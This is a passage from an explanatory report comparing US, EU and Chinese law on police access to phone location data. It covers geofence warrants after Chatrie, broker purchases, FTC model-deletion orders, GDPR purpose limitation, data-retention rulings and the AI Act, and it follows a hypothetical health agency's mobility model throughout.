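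### Whether a geofence warrant can be valid

The Court sent the question of whether the warrant in Chatrie's case was valid back to the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, which does not appear to have ruled yet. The day after its decision, the Court also told two other courts to reconsider geofence cases, according to Mealey's *U.S. Supreme Court Vacates And Remands 2 Geofence Warrant Rulings* (2026).

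Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have ruled that at least the second and third steps were unlawful. The warrant let police choose whom to examine more closely without returning to a judge. They first asked for fuller data on all 19 users and narrowed the list to nine only because Google insisted. The data on three of those nine showed visits to sensitive places, including homes, a school and a hospital.

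Laperruque and Ringrose describe three standards that courts might adopt for geofence warrants. The strictest would require probable cause to suspect everyone inside the geofence, which would rule out nearly all such warrants. A looser one, which Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested at the hearing, would require probable cause that everyone inside was either a suspect or a witness. Under the third, courts would judge each request by its area, duration and supervision.

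Under Kavanaugh's standard, police investigating the Harbour fire might get a warrant for phones within 50 metres of the building, but probably not for all 1,840 phones that used the Harbour towers that hour, since most of their owners would have seen nothing. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit went further in 2024 and described geofence warrants as general warrants, which the Fourth Amendment forbids.

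Chatrie will probably stay convicted even if the Virginia warrant was invalid, because courts can admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a warrant that later proves defective. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), this exception will probably apply, but the ruling is important for future police work because many other apps still collect locations.

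Lopez, a law professor and former Justice Department official, doubts that judges will set strict limits. They usually consider whether a search was lawful after it has found evidence against the defendant. Judges had also signed the 3,000 or so warrants that Google objected to as too broad. Their approval of those warrants is strong evidence that a warrant requirement alone does not guarantee careful review, although this evidence relies on Google's own account of its objections.

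### Whether police can buy what they would otherwise need a warrant for

*Carpenter* and *Chatrie* both involved data that police demanded from a company. According to Resch, no court appears to have ruled directly on whether an agency needs a warrant to buy similar data from a broker.

The government mainly argues that buying data involves no compulsion, since the company sells it willingly and the Fourth Amendment does not restrict private sellers. Agencies can also argue that police may generally observe what the public can observe. The Supreme Court has allowed police to look into a garden from an aircraft and to search rubbish left at the kerb, so by the same reasoning they might look at data that any company can buy. The immigration agency ICE has also argued that purchased data raises no constitutional problem because it comes with advertising identifiers instead of phone numbers.

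The ICE argument is weak because the Court in *Chatrie* treated all three steps as parts of a search process, even though Google supplied no names in the first two. The re-identification studies also show that a phone's overnight location often identifies its owner without a name attached.

Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, compares buying location data to paying a landlord for a key instead of getting a warrant to search a tenant's home. The comparison shows why payment alone should not remove the need for a warrant, but it is inexact because a broker usually has a legal right to sell its copy of the data, while a landlord has no right to let police search a tenant's home.

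Both sides can cite the wording of Kagan's opinion. She wrote near the start that police intrude on privacy when they "demand" location records, which fits the government's distinction between demands and purchases. But she concluded that the government conducts a search when it "accesses" such records, and a buyer also accesses them. She also wrote that phone users do not share data in a way that lets companies freely pass it to the government.

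Her reasons mostly concern what officials can learn about people, and they learn the same things whether they pay or not. It would be odd to require a warrant for two hours of data from Google but not for two years of data from a broker. On balance, *Chatrie* strengthens the argument for requiring a warrant for purchased data. That argument is weakest on public availability, since brokers sell their data and Google did not offer Location History for sale.

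Gorsuch's approach may help less here than it did in *Chatrie*. Google's users could edit and delete their Location History, but most people do not know which brokers have their data and cannot change it.

A ruling on purchased data could take years. Defendants rarely learn that an investigation began with such data, so they can't challenge its use. The Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie* seven years after the warrant was issued.

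### Bills in Congress

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop police and intelligence agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The House of Representatives passed a version in April 2024 by 219 to 199, but the Senate never voted on it. The current version is Title II of a bipartisan bill, S. 4082, which was still pending in August 2026, according to Lopez.

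The 2024 version would also have barred other government agencies from sharing purchased personal records with police or intelligence agencies, so a health agency could not have passed on trajectories it bought from a broker. However, the ban covered only records obtained in exchange for something of value. The CDC first received SafeGraph's data for free, and a gift of individual records might have fallen outside the ban.

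Supporters of limits on purchases tried to add them to the renewal of Section 702, a law that allows surveillance of foreigners abroad that also captures some Americans' messages. Congress could not agree, and Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. Resch expects surveillance under existing approvals to continue until about March 2027. If Congress considers renewal before then, supporters will have another chance to add the limits.

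Congress has also considered a general privacy law. Opponents of a Republican proposal said at a House hearing that it was too favourable to companies, according to Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*.

### The fines against AT&T and Verizon

For decades, Section 222 of the Communications Act has required phone operators to protect customer data. They generally need a customer's approval before sharing location data, but they may share aggregated data with individual identities removed.

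AT&T, Verizon and other operators gave third parties access to customers' locations through contracts with aggregators, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with FCC power in forfeiture process* (2026). AT&T closed its programme by March 2019 after press reports of misuse. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone operators, proposed a $57 million fine against AT&T in 2020, according to Oyez, a Supreme Court archive. In 2024, the FCC confirmed fines against AT&T and Verizon totalling about $100 million.

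The companies argued that the FCC had violated their right to a jury trial. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by eight votes to one on 4 June 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts said the FCC's orders "did not create an obligation to pay", as quoted by KIRO 7. If a company refuses to pay, the government has to sue it, and the company can then have a jury trial. Justice Thomas dissented because he thought the FCC needed a court order first.

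The decision preserves the FCC's power, but enforcement is slow. Six years after the FCC proposed the fine, AT&T still had no binding duty to pay it. The threat of a fine also depends on whether the Justice Department is willing to sue.

T-Mobile (2026) petitioned the Supreme Court to decide whether Section 222 protects only locations connected with calls. If it does, operators could more freely share the locations their networks collect from idle phones, which can reveal more about a person's day than call locations do. Section 222 does not cover weather apps or data brokers in either case.

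### Federal Trade Commission orders and the deletion of models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, can act against location brokers that engage in unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2024 it reached settlements with X-Mode, InMarket, Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla, all of which had collected or sold phone locations. It alleged, among other things, that companies had used data without checking whether people had agreed. According to Resch, the FTC also alleged that Gravy obtained some of its data from suppliers that had bought it from other suppliers.

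The terms differ by company. X-Mode and Gravy may not sell data about visits to sensitive places, such as clinics, places of worship and shelters. Mobilewalla may not keep data from advertising auctions for purposes other than bidding. If one of these companies had been selling data about Mara's visit to the Harbour clinic, it would have had to stop.

The orders also require the companies to delete old location data and products they made from it. The X-Mode order defines those products to include models and algorithms, so it would cover a mobility prediction model trained on the data. The FTC used the same remedy in 2021 against Everalbum, a photo app that had trained face-recognition models on users' pictures.

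X-Mode could keep old data if it obtained people's consent or removed enough detail, for example by making the data no longer identifiable. That exception could be generous if the company did little more than replace names with codes. The orders bind only the companies named in them, so they would not require a customer that had trained its own model on X-Mode's data to delete that model.

The order against Gravy and its subsidiary Venntel, a supplier to federal agencies, contains exceptions for national security and law enforcement. A retailer could therefore lose access to data about clinic visits while a federal agency keeps it.

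### State laws on selling precise locations

Nearly two dozen states have general privacy laws, by Law360's count. Most require companies to get consent before using precise location data, and a tap on a pop-up is often enough. Maryland and Oregon ban the sale of precise location data even with consent. Maryland's law took effect in October 2025 and Oregon's ban in January 2026.

Both states count a location as precise if it places a person or device within 1,750 feet, or about 530 metres. The 500-metre squares that many mobility researchers use are therefore precise enough to fall under the bans. Cell tower location data from cities is also precise enough, according to Bureau of Transportation Statistics figures, but much of the rural data is not.

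Other states protect particular places or restrict the government:

- Washington restricts private companies from setting up geofences around health-care facilities.
- California restricts the collection and sharing of locations related to abortion services.
- Utah generally requires police to get a warrant for geofence data.
- Montana passed a law in 2025 that bars its state and local agencies from buying sensitive electronic data, including precise locations, when they would otherwise need a warrant or similar order.

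California also lets its residents send a single deletion request to every registered data broker. Brokers had to start processing these requests in August 2026.

Montana's law comes closest to closing the gap that lets government agencies buy location data without a warrant, but such a state law cannot bind federal agencies. Privacy laws aimed at companies also usually let them cooperate with police. A sales ban can still help indirectly, because if a broker cannot buy precise location data from Oregon, it cannot resell that data to a federal agency.

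### The rule on bulk data transfers abroad

Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has restricted the transfer of Americans' sensitive data to countries the government regards as a threat, including China, Russia and Iran. It bans data brokers from selling those countries precise locations from more than 1,000 American devices over 12 months. A location counts as precise if it is accurate to within 1,000 metres. SafeGraph's data comes from at least 20 million phones a day, which is at least 20,000 times the limit.

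The rule is stricter than most American privacy law in one respect, because it applies even if the seller has removed names or encrypted the data. The government evidently accepts that a foreign intelligence service could still identify the people in it. The government has not applied the same reasoning to its own agencies' purchases, which the rule does not restrict.

The rule also covers models that can leak their training data. In one of its examples, a company trains a chatbot on bulk health data and sells its foreign parent company access to the chatbot. If the company knows or should know that users can make the chatbot reveal the data, selling access counts as selling the data. The same reasoning could apply to a mobility prediction model that had memorised trajectories, which would give a seller good reason to test for memorisation before selling access.

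### Why health-privacy law often does not apply

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects medical information held by health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and companies that handle the information for them. Because the protection depends on who has the information, it usually does not apply to phone operators, app developers or data brokers.

The law therefore protects the Harbour clinic's record of Mara's appointment but not her phone's record that she spent 40 minutes there, even though the phone record may reveal nearly as much.

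HIPAA sets standards for removing identities from hospital data, but a broker can sell positions accurate to a few metres without meeting any such standard. One of HIPAA's two methods requires a hospital to delete nearly all dates and all areas smaller than a state, except the first three digits of some ZIP codes. A trajectory edited this way would contain almost nothing useful for predicting daily movement.

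Privacy law also covers health agencies only partly. HIPAA lets a hospital give patient data to a public-health agency without the patient's permission, for example to track an infection. If the agency does not itself provide care or insurance, HIPAA generally does not control what it then does with the data. Other laws may, particularly state laws on the confidentiality of disease reports, but these often cover named patients and not phone records.

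### The police request in Mara's city

If Mara's city were in the United States, the answer to the police investigating the fire would depend on what they requested and from whom.

| What police want | Would they need a warrant? |
|---|---|
| Records of phones near tower H1, from the operator | Very probably |
| The same records, from the health agency | Unclear |
| Phone positions in Harbour, from a broker | Unclear |
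| The table of flows between districts | Almost certainly not |
| A prediction of where a suspect will go next | Probably not for the prediction itself |
| Mara's clinic visit, extracted from the model | Unclear, with a strong argument that they would |

The health agency might have had trouble getting the raw records. The Stored Communications Act bars phone operators from voluntarily giving customer records to any government agency, with exceptions such as consent and emergencies that threaten life. A severe outbreak might qualify as an emergency, but months of routine forecasting would be harder to justify. These limits give an American health agency another reason to accept only counts or to buy location data from brokers, most of whom the Act does not bind.

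If the agency did have the records, *Chatrie* does not settle whether it could give them to police. Courts have often allowed one government body to share lawfully collected information with another without treating the transfer as a new search. Mara's lawyer could cite *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), in which a public hospital had tested pregnant patients for cocaine and passed positive results to police. The Supreme Court ruled that this required the patients' consent or a warrant. But police had helped design that programme, so an agency that collected phone records to fight an outbreak, and heard from police only months later, would have a better defence.

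The flow table raises much less difficulty. Kagan's opinion protects a person's interest in records of their own phone's movements, and the figure of 12,480 trips from Centre to Harbour doesn't describe any one person's movements. Section 222 also lets operators share aggregated data. The table could raise more difficulty if the counts were so small, or the tables overlapped so much, that police could work out where one phone had been.

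The legality of a prediction about a suspect depends first on how police got the suspect's recent locations. They would need a warrant to demand them from a phone operator. If police obtained the locations lawfully, running them through the agency's model would probably not count as another search, because it would reveal no new record about the suspect. A court might disagree if the model became accurate enough to replace tracking. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), which involved a heat sensor aimed at a house, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that police do not conduct a search if they only infer what is happening inside.

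Extracting Mara's clinic visit from the model would be closer to taking the record itself. Alito argued in *Chatrie* that Google gave police only a spreadsheet of facts drawn from its files, not the files themselves. The majority still found a search, which suggests that police cannot avoid the Fourth Amendment just because a computer has put someone's past movements into a new form. Police could reply that the model had only guessed. The model's owner might then need a memorisation test to show whether the answer came from Mara's records or from other people's habits.

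Mara might have no practical way to raise any of these arguments. Courts usually remedy an unlawful search by excluding the evidence from a criminal trial, and she may never be tried. A suspect on trial could not rely on her rights, because defendants can challenge only searches that violated their own rights. If police used the model to find that suspect, no one in court could object on behalf of the million subscribers whose movement data trained it.

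## European data-protection law, the EU AI Act and international rules

European Union (EU) law controls what organisations, from phone operators to health agencies, may do with personal data and ties each use to a purpose, whereas American law mostly controls how police obtain location data. The main EU law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It lists location data among the details that can identify a person, so Mara's records under the code 7F3A usually count as personal data even without her name. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, such as a flow table with large counts.

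### Purpose limitation and the compatibility test

Purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to use them later in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. Unless people consent or a law authorises the new use, the organisation must consider at least five factors to decide whether the new use is compatible. The table shows how these factors apply to two new uses of records that the health agency in Mara's city collected to forecast an outbreak.

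| Factor | Forecasting next winter's influenza | Investigating the Harbour fire |
|---|---|---|
| Link between old and new purpose | Close, since both are disease forecasts | None |
| Context in which the agency got the data | People would probably expect this use | People would not expect a health agency to help find suspects |
| Nature of the data | Includes clinic visits | Includes clinic visits |
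| Consequences for people | None for any one person | Questioning or arrest |
| Safeguards | Codes replace names | Police want to link a code to a name |

The influenza forecast would probably pass, and the fire investigation would almost certainly fail. However, the GDPR does not specify how much each factor counts or what is enough to pass, and each organisation is the first to judge its own plans.

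The GDPR also makes data minimisation a legal duty. A health agency that needs only flows between districts could break the law by collecting trajectories, even if it never misused them.

### Research, statistics and health data

Under the GDPR, reusing personal data for scientific research or statistics counts as compatible with the original purpose, provided the organisation has safeguards. Researchers must use data that identify nobody if they can achieve their aim that way. The regulation's introductory notes, which guide courts but do not bind them, define research broadly enough to include public-health studies, technological development and privately funded work. A company that trains a mobility prediction model could therefore often rely on this exception.

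The exception does not cover every later use of the data. According to the same notes, nobody should use data processed for statistics, or the results, to support decisions about a particular person. An agency that relied on the exception to build its flow tables could hardly then give police the underlying records of 7F3A.

The GDPR bans the use of health data unless an exception applies, such as a public-health law with suitable safeguards. Unlike American health-privacy law, the ban depends on what the data reveal, not on who holds them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in 2022 that data can be sensitive because of what others can infer from them, in that case an official's sexual orientation from the name of the official's partner. By the same reasoning, location records that show a phone regularly at a tuberculosis clinic could be health data.

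In a 2023 case involving Meta, the CJEU held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole set. Almost any large collection of precise trajectories includes visits to clinics and places of worship, so a strict reading would put most of the location-data trade under the ban unless people had given explicit consent. Regulators have not generally applied the ruling that strictly.

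### National laws that give police access

National laws can override purpose limitation to help police investigate crime, or for other aims such as public security and public health. Such a law must be necessary and proportionate. If it restricts people's rights under the GDPR, it must also specify, where relevant, which data it covers, how long authorities may keep them and what safeguards prevent abuse. Police access to the data therefore varies by country. National laws can also be stricter than the GDPR, as with Germany's ban on using Covid-19 contact data for other purposes.

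The GDPR's recitals also accept that an organisation may have a legitimate interest in reporting a possible crime and sending police the relevant data, unless it has a duty of secrecy. But public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests when they perform their official tasks. An app developer could therefore volunteer Mara's location to the police on this ground, while the health agency would need a different legal basis.

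People may not learn of such transfers. Organisations have to disclose who will receive people's data, but the GDPR's definition of a recipient leaves out authorities that obtain data for a particular inquiry. The agency's privacy notice could therefore be complete without mentioning the police.

### The stricter rule for phone operators

Phone operators must also follow the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, whose requirements each EU country has to put into its own law. Where the directive has a more specific rule than the GDPR, that rule takes priority.

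Call detail records are traffic data, meaning data that an operator uses to carry a call or bill for it. Article 6 of the directive, quoted in EdLaw's *Traffic data and location data*, requires operators to erase or anonymize traffic data once they no longer need the data to transmit the call. Operators may keep what they need for billing, and may use some data for marketing or extra services if customers consent. Article 9 (*Location data other than traffic data*) covers other positions that a network records, probably including many from idle phones. Operators may use these positions only if the data are anonymous or if customers consent to a service that needs them.

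EU law therefore comes close to requiring the FlowKit design, in which the operator sends a health agency only the finished table. So during the Covid-19 pandemic, the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked operators for aggregated data.

Article 15 of the ePrivacy Directive lets EU countries pass laws that make exceptions to its confidentiality rules. The permitted reasons include national security, public security and the investigation of crime, but not public health. A government that wanted individual records to fight an epidemic would have to argue that the epidemic threatened public security, so police have a clearer route to an operator's individual records than epidemiologists do.

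Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, rather than Article 6 or 9 of the GDPR, requires a weather app to get consent before reading a phone's location. The same provision led to cookie banners.

### Limits on storing records for police

Police can obtain old phone records only if the operator still has them. In 2006 an EU directive required operators to keep everyone's traffic and location data for six months to two years. The CJEU struck the directive down in 2014 and has since limited the national laws that replaced it.

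The most important rulings came in October 2020, in cases from France, Belgium and the United Kingdom. The CJEU's *Judgments in Case C-623/17, Privacy International* (2020) confirmed that countries may not make operators keep or hand over everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime in general or to protect national security. A country facing a serious threat to national security can still order general storage, but only for as long as strictly necessary. According to SCL's *General retention of data is permitted only for national security concerns* (2020), the country may extend this period if the threat continues. The CJEU also required that a court or independent body whose decisions are binding be able to review the order.

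A country may order targeted storage of data, for example from a particular area or group of people, to investigate serious crime. *Mapping CJEU limits on data retention frameworks* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS), describes a hierarchy in which more serious aims justify more intrusive storage. In 2022 the CJEU ruled that police may not use data stored under the national-security exception to investigate ordinary serious crime.

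The CJEU rejected Germany's data-retention law in September 2022 despite its shorter storage periods. The law required operators to keep location data for four weeks and other traffic data for ten, and the German court thought this reduced the risk of detailed conclusions about people's lives, according to the law firm Wiggin. Four weeks of location data is more than enough to find a person's home, workplace and weekly clinic visit.

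In a 2021 Estonian case, the CJEU also restricted police access to traffic or location data that reveal details of someone's private life. Police may obtain such data, even for a short period, only to fight serious crime or prevent serious threats to public security. A court or independent body must normally approve the request first, and a prosecutor who runs the investigation does not count as independent. The US Supreme Court took a similar view of short periods in *Chatrie*, but it has not limited geofence warrants to serious crime.

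### The separate rules for police

The Law Enforcement Directive, adopted on the same day in 2016 as the GDPR, applies instead of the GDPR when police process data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. If the health agency sends Mara's records to police, the GDPR governs the agency's decision to send them, and the directive governs what police then do with them.

The Law Enforcement Directive is more permissive than the GDPR. Police do not need consent, and they may reuse data from one investigation in another if a law allows it and the reuse is necessary and proportionate. The directive requires only that data not be excessive for the purpose, while the GDPR limits them to what is necessary.

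Some of its rules would still help Mara. Police have to distinguish as far as possible between suspects, victims, witnesses and other people, so they should not record the owners of all 1,840 phones near the fire as suspects. They may use health data only where strictly necessary. They may not use profiling that leads to discrimination based on sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or religion.

Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act covers activities outside the scope of EU law, such as national security. The CJEU ruled in 2020 that EU law still protects people when a government orders a phone operator to store or transmit data for a security agency, because the operator's own activities fall under it. If the agency collects the signals itself, only national law and human-rights treaties apply.

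### When a trained model counts as anonymous

The GDPR has no specific rule for trained models. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, proposed a test in December 2024 at the request of Ireland's regulator. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model is anonymous only if both of the following are very unlikely for every person in the training data:

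- someone extracts that person's data directly from the model
- someone obtains the data from the model's answers, deliberately or by accident.

Regulators have to consider every method that the model's owner or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people in the training data. They take into account the cost, the time, the available technology and how distinctive the training records are. Trajectories are highly distinctive, and language-model agents have made identification attempts cheap.

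The requirement to protect every person matters for mobility models because they memorise some people's data much more than others'. Suppose an attack on the health agency's model reveals the workplace of one in 10,000 subscribers overall, but of one in five among 500 people with very regular routines. The attack would expose about 100 of those 500 people, so the agency could not call the model anonymous by citing the low overall rate.

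A model designed to return information about people in its training data can never be anonymous under the EDPB's opinion. The opinion's example is a model that imitates a particular person's voice. TraXion, which models each person separately, looks like a similar case.

The EDPB expects different levels of testing for a public model, which unknown people can attack in unknown ways, and a model that only employees can use. MoveGCL's developers have published it, so it would need stronger evidence than a model that never leaves an agency's servers. The EDPB also notes that resisting known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". Regulators should also look at safeguards such as differential privacy and at records of who tested the model and how. An owner without adequate records may be in breach even if nobody has extracted any data from the model.

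The EDPB sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant", so two regulators could reach different conclusions about the same model. It also left out questions that matter for police reuse. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* notes that these included purpose compatibility, profiling and sensitive data.

The opinion does cover models that a developer trained unlawfully. If such a model still contains personal data, another organisation that wants to use it should check where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a breach. If the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later use, and the earlier breach should not make that use unlawful. American regulators have been stricter in some cases. The order against the broker X-Mode, for example, covered models whether or not they were anonymous.

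The same logic weakens purpose limitation. That rule applies only to personal data, so a health agency that proved its model anonymous could lend it to police for a different purpose. Mara's data would be protected from extraction, but police could still use the model to make predictions about a suspect.

### *EDPS v SRB* and pseudonymous data

A similar question arises when an operator replaces names with codes and sends the records to someone who does not have the key. The CJEU addressed it in September 2025 in a case about a failed Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that handles failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors. It passed some of these comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes instead of names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told the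 shareholders and creditors that it was sharing the comments.

According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), whether pseudonymous data are personal data can depend on who holds them. The case concerned comments that the Single Resolution Board (SRB) collected and shared with Deloitte in pseudonymous form. Such comments can be personal data for the SRB, which can look up the names, but not for a recipient that has no realistic way to identify who wrote them. However, the SRB's duty to inform people depended on whether it could identify them itself when it collected the comments, not on whether Deloitte could. The CJEU set aside a lower court's ruling in favour of the SRB and sent the case back.

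The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* explains that the GDPR defines personal data the same way. Mara's operator would therefore have to tell her that it planned to give her records to a health agency, even if the agency could not identify her.

It is less clear whether the records would be personal data for the agency. A trajectory is usually distinctive enough to single someone out, which favours treating the records as personal. But the CJEU held in 2016 that a means of identification is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it or it would take disproportionate effort. The agency could argue that it has no list of home addresses and that the law bans it from seeking names. This argument is stronger for tower records than for precise positions from apps.

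The agency could not avoid the GDPR by claiming that 7F3A was just a code if it sent the records to police, because they can ask the operator for the name. In the 2016 case on internet addresses, the CJEU treated a legal route to a provider's customer records as a realistic method of identification. It added in 2023 that data can become personal when their holder makes them available to someone who can identify the people in them.

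### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. One change would have narrowed the definition of personal data so that information would not be personal for an organisation that could not identify the person, even if a later recipient could. That wording might have let the health agency send Mara's coded records to police without following the GDPR.

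National governments rejected this change. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that in October 2026 they agreed a negotiating position that keeps the current definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation. The EDPB and EDPS had opposed the narrower definition in a joint opinion.

The governments also want to make it easier to train AI models on personal data, including some sensitive data, with safeguards. The privacy group noyb said in *AI* (2026) that this would create "massive loopholes for AI". The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv had the opposite complaint, accusing governments of retreating from simplification in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*. For people in location datasets, the decision to keep the definition probably matters more than the training rules, because coded trajectories will mostly remain under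 the GDPR. But easier training rules could lead more companies to build models from them.

None of these changes to the GDPR or the ePrivacy Directive is law yet. Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Parliament had not agreed on its position when governments settled theirs, and final negotiations cannot start until it does.

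### What the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to how people use them. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Police could not lawfully use a system that labelled someone a likely arsonist because of their travel pattern. The ban does not cover systems that help officers assess someone's involvement in a crime when objective facts already link that person to it.

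The Act also sets requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, documentation, accuracy tests and human oversight. These systems include tools for profiling people in criminal investigations and assessing the risk a migrant poses. EU law defines profiling to include predicting a person's location or movements, so a mobility prediction model used to find a suspect would probably count as high-risk.

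Police do not have to meet these requirements until 2 December 2027. The requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed them, according to National Law Review. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that legislators separated the amendment from the Digital Omnibus so that it would take effect before the August deadline.

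| Use of a model | Rule in the AI Act | Applies in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting from her movements alone that Mara will commit a crime | Banned | Yes |
| Predicting where a known suspect will go next | Probably high-risk | No |
| Assessing the security risk posed by a migrant | High-risk | No |
| Ranking districts for police patrols | Generally neither banned nor high-risk | – |
| Forecasting infections by district | Generally neither banned nor high-risk | – |
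| Any use solely for national security | Outside the Act | – |

The EU AI Act does little about maps that direct police to neighbourhoods. Under the Commission's guidance, location-based crime prediction generally falls outside the Act's ban on some forms of crime prediction, unless police use the result to score individual residents. A system that sent officers to Northside because of PDFM embeddings would probably fall outside both the ban and most of the high-risk rules. Discrimination law would still apply, but residents would need evidence of how police chose the area.

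The AI Act's exclusion for national security depends on what a system is used for, regardless of who built it. If an intelligence service took over a health agency's epidemic model and used it only for national security, that use would fall outside the Act. If police then used the same model in a criminal investigation, the Act would apply again.

### Human-rights and international health rules

Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty with more than 170 parties, forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. The committee that monitors the treaty has interpreted this to mean that any interference must have a basis in law, be necessary and be proportionate to a legitimate aim. Collecting a million individual trajectories would fail the necessity test if total flows between districts gave equally good forecasts. Governments can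 suspend the right to privacy in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. The committee can criticise a country but cannot force it to act.

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, contain a rule much closer to purpose limitation. Article 45 requires countries to keep identifiable health information confidential when they receive it under the Regulations from another country or the World Health Organization. They may use personal data when essential to manage a public-health risk, but the data must not be excessive, and countries must not process them further in ways incompatible with that purpose or keep them longer than necessary.

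Article 45 would cover a notice that an infected traveller had arrived on a certain flight. It probably would not cover phone records that a health agency obtained from an operator in its own country. The article also leaves much of the detail to national law and has no court to enforce it, so it adds little to the protection Mara would already have under the GDPR.

### China's rules on the same data

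The text of China's Personal Information Protection Law resembles the GDPR but is stricter about location data. It lists a person's movements as sensitive information in their own right, so a trajectory qualifies whether or not it reveals something like a clinic visit. Organisations need a specific purpose and strict protection to process such data, and if they rely on consent, they must ask for it separately. The law also allows them to process data without consent to respond to a public-health emergency.

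The main difference is in the limits on the state. Government bodies must stay within their legal powers, but no independent regulator supervises the police or security services. The Data Security Law requires organisations to cooperate when these services request data for national security or criminal investigations. The services need internal approval under strict procedures, but not a court order. For example, the bank depositors in Henan had no independent data-protection authority that could order officials to stop misusing their health codes.

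### The police request under EU law

If Mara's city were in the EU, the health agency would probably never have received a million trajectories, because the operator would have had to anonymize the data first unless a special law allowed the transfer. Police who asked the agency for help would then find only flow tables. The next table assumes that such a law existed and the agency trained its model on the trajectories.

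| What police want | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| Records of phones near tower H1, from the operator | Yes, if the fire is a serious crime, a court or independent body approves, and the operator lawfully has the records |
| The same records, from the health agency | Only if a national law specifically allows it |
| Phone positions in Harbour, from a broker | Unclear, and the broker may lack valid consent |
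| The table of flows between districts | Yes |
| A prediction of where a suspect will go next | Probably, if national law allows the profiling |
| Mara's clinic visit, extracted from the model | Very hard to justify |

The request to the health agency raises the hardest question, which no ruling appears to settle. The CJEU's rulings on police access concern data from phone operators, so police might try to avoid the requirement for prior approval by asking the agency instead. Mara's lawyer could reply that the records reveal just as much wherever they are stored, and that EU rights to privacy and data protection should require the same safeguards. The lawyer's argument seems better, because otherwise a transfer made for health reasons would weaken Mara's protection against the police.

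Whether the agency can give police the model depends on whether the model is anonymous. If it is not, giving police a copy to investigate one fire could disclose data about any of a million people, which would be hard to call proportionate. The agency could reduce this problem by keeping the model, running the suspect's locations through it and giving police only the prediction. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR would not prevent the transfer, although the Law Enforcement Directive would still apply to the suspect's locations.

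### Where enforcement has been weak

Fines under the GDPR can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Some regulators use this power. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page from the German news site netzpolitik.org, lists a 2026 report that a Microsoft subsidiary has to pay a record fine over sensitive data from Grindr.

The trade in location data has nevertheless continued. In 2024, reporters from netzpolitik.org and the public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk obtained 3.6 billion phone positions from Germany as a free sample from an American broker. Most of the people in the sample had probably tapped a consent pop-up at some point, but it seems unlikely that they had agreed to have their movements given to strangers for free.

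Public bodies often face no fine because the GDPR lets each country decide whether regulators can fine them. Germany generally exempts its authorities. In the Luca case, the commissioner issued only a formal objection. A health agency that helped police unlawfully might face little more than criticism.

National governments have also been slow to follow the CJEU on phone records. EPRS describes a fragmented set of national laws since 2014, which leaves operators uncertain about what they must store. In 2021, France's highest administrative court decided that continuing security threats justified general storage of phone records, and it left police a way to use the stored data against serious crime. Rojszczak argues in *National Security and Retention of Telecommunications Data* that this decision distorted the CJEU's position. If a government can declare the same temporary threat again each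 year, operators may end up storing everyone's locations permanently.

Lawmakers can also change the rules after a regulator enforces them. In January 2022 the EDPS ordered Europol, the EU's police agency, to delete data about people with no established link to crime. By June the EU had amended Europol's regulation to let the agency keep much of the data.
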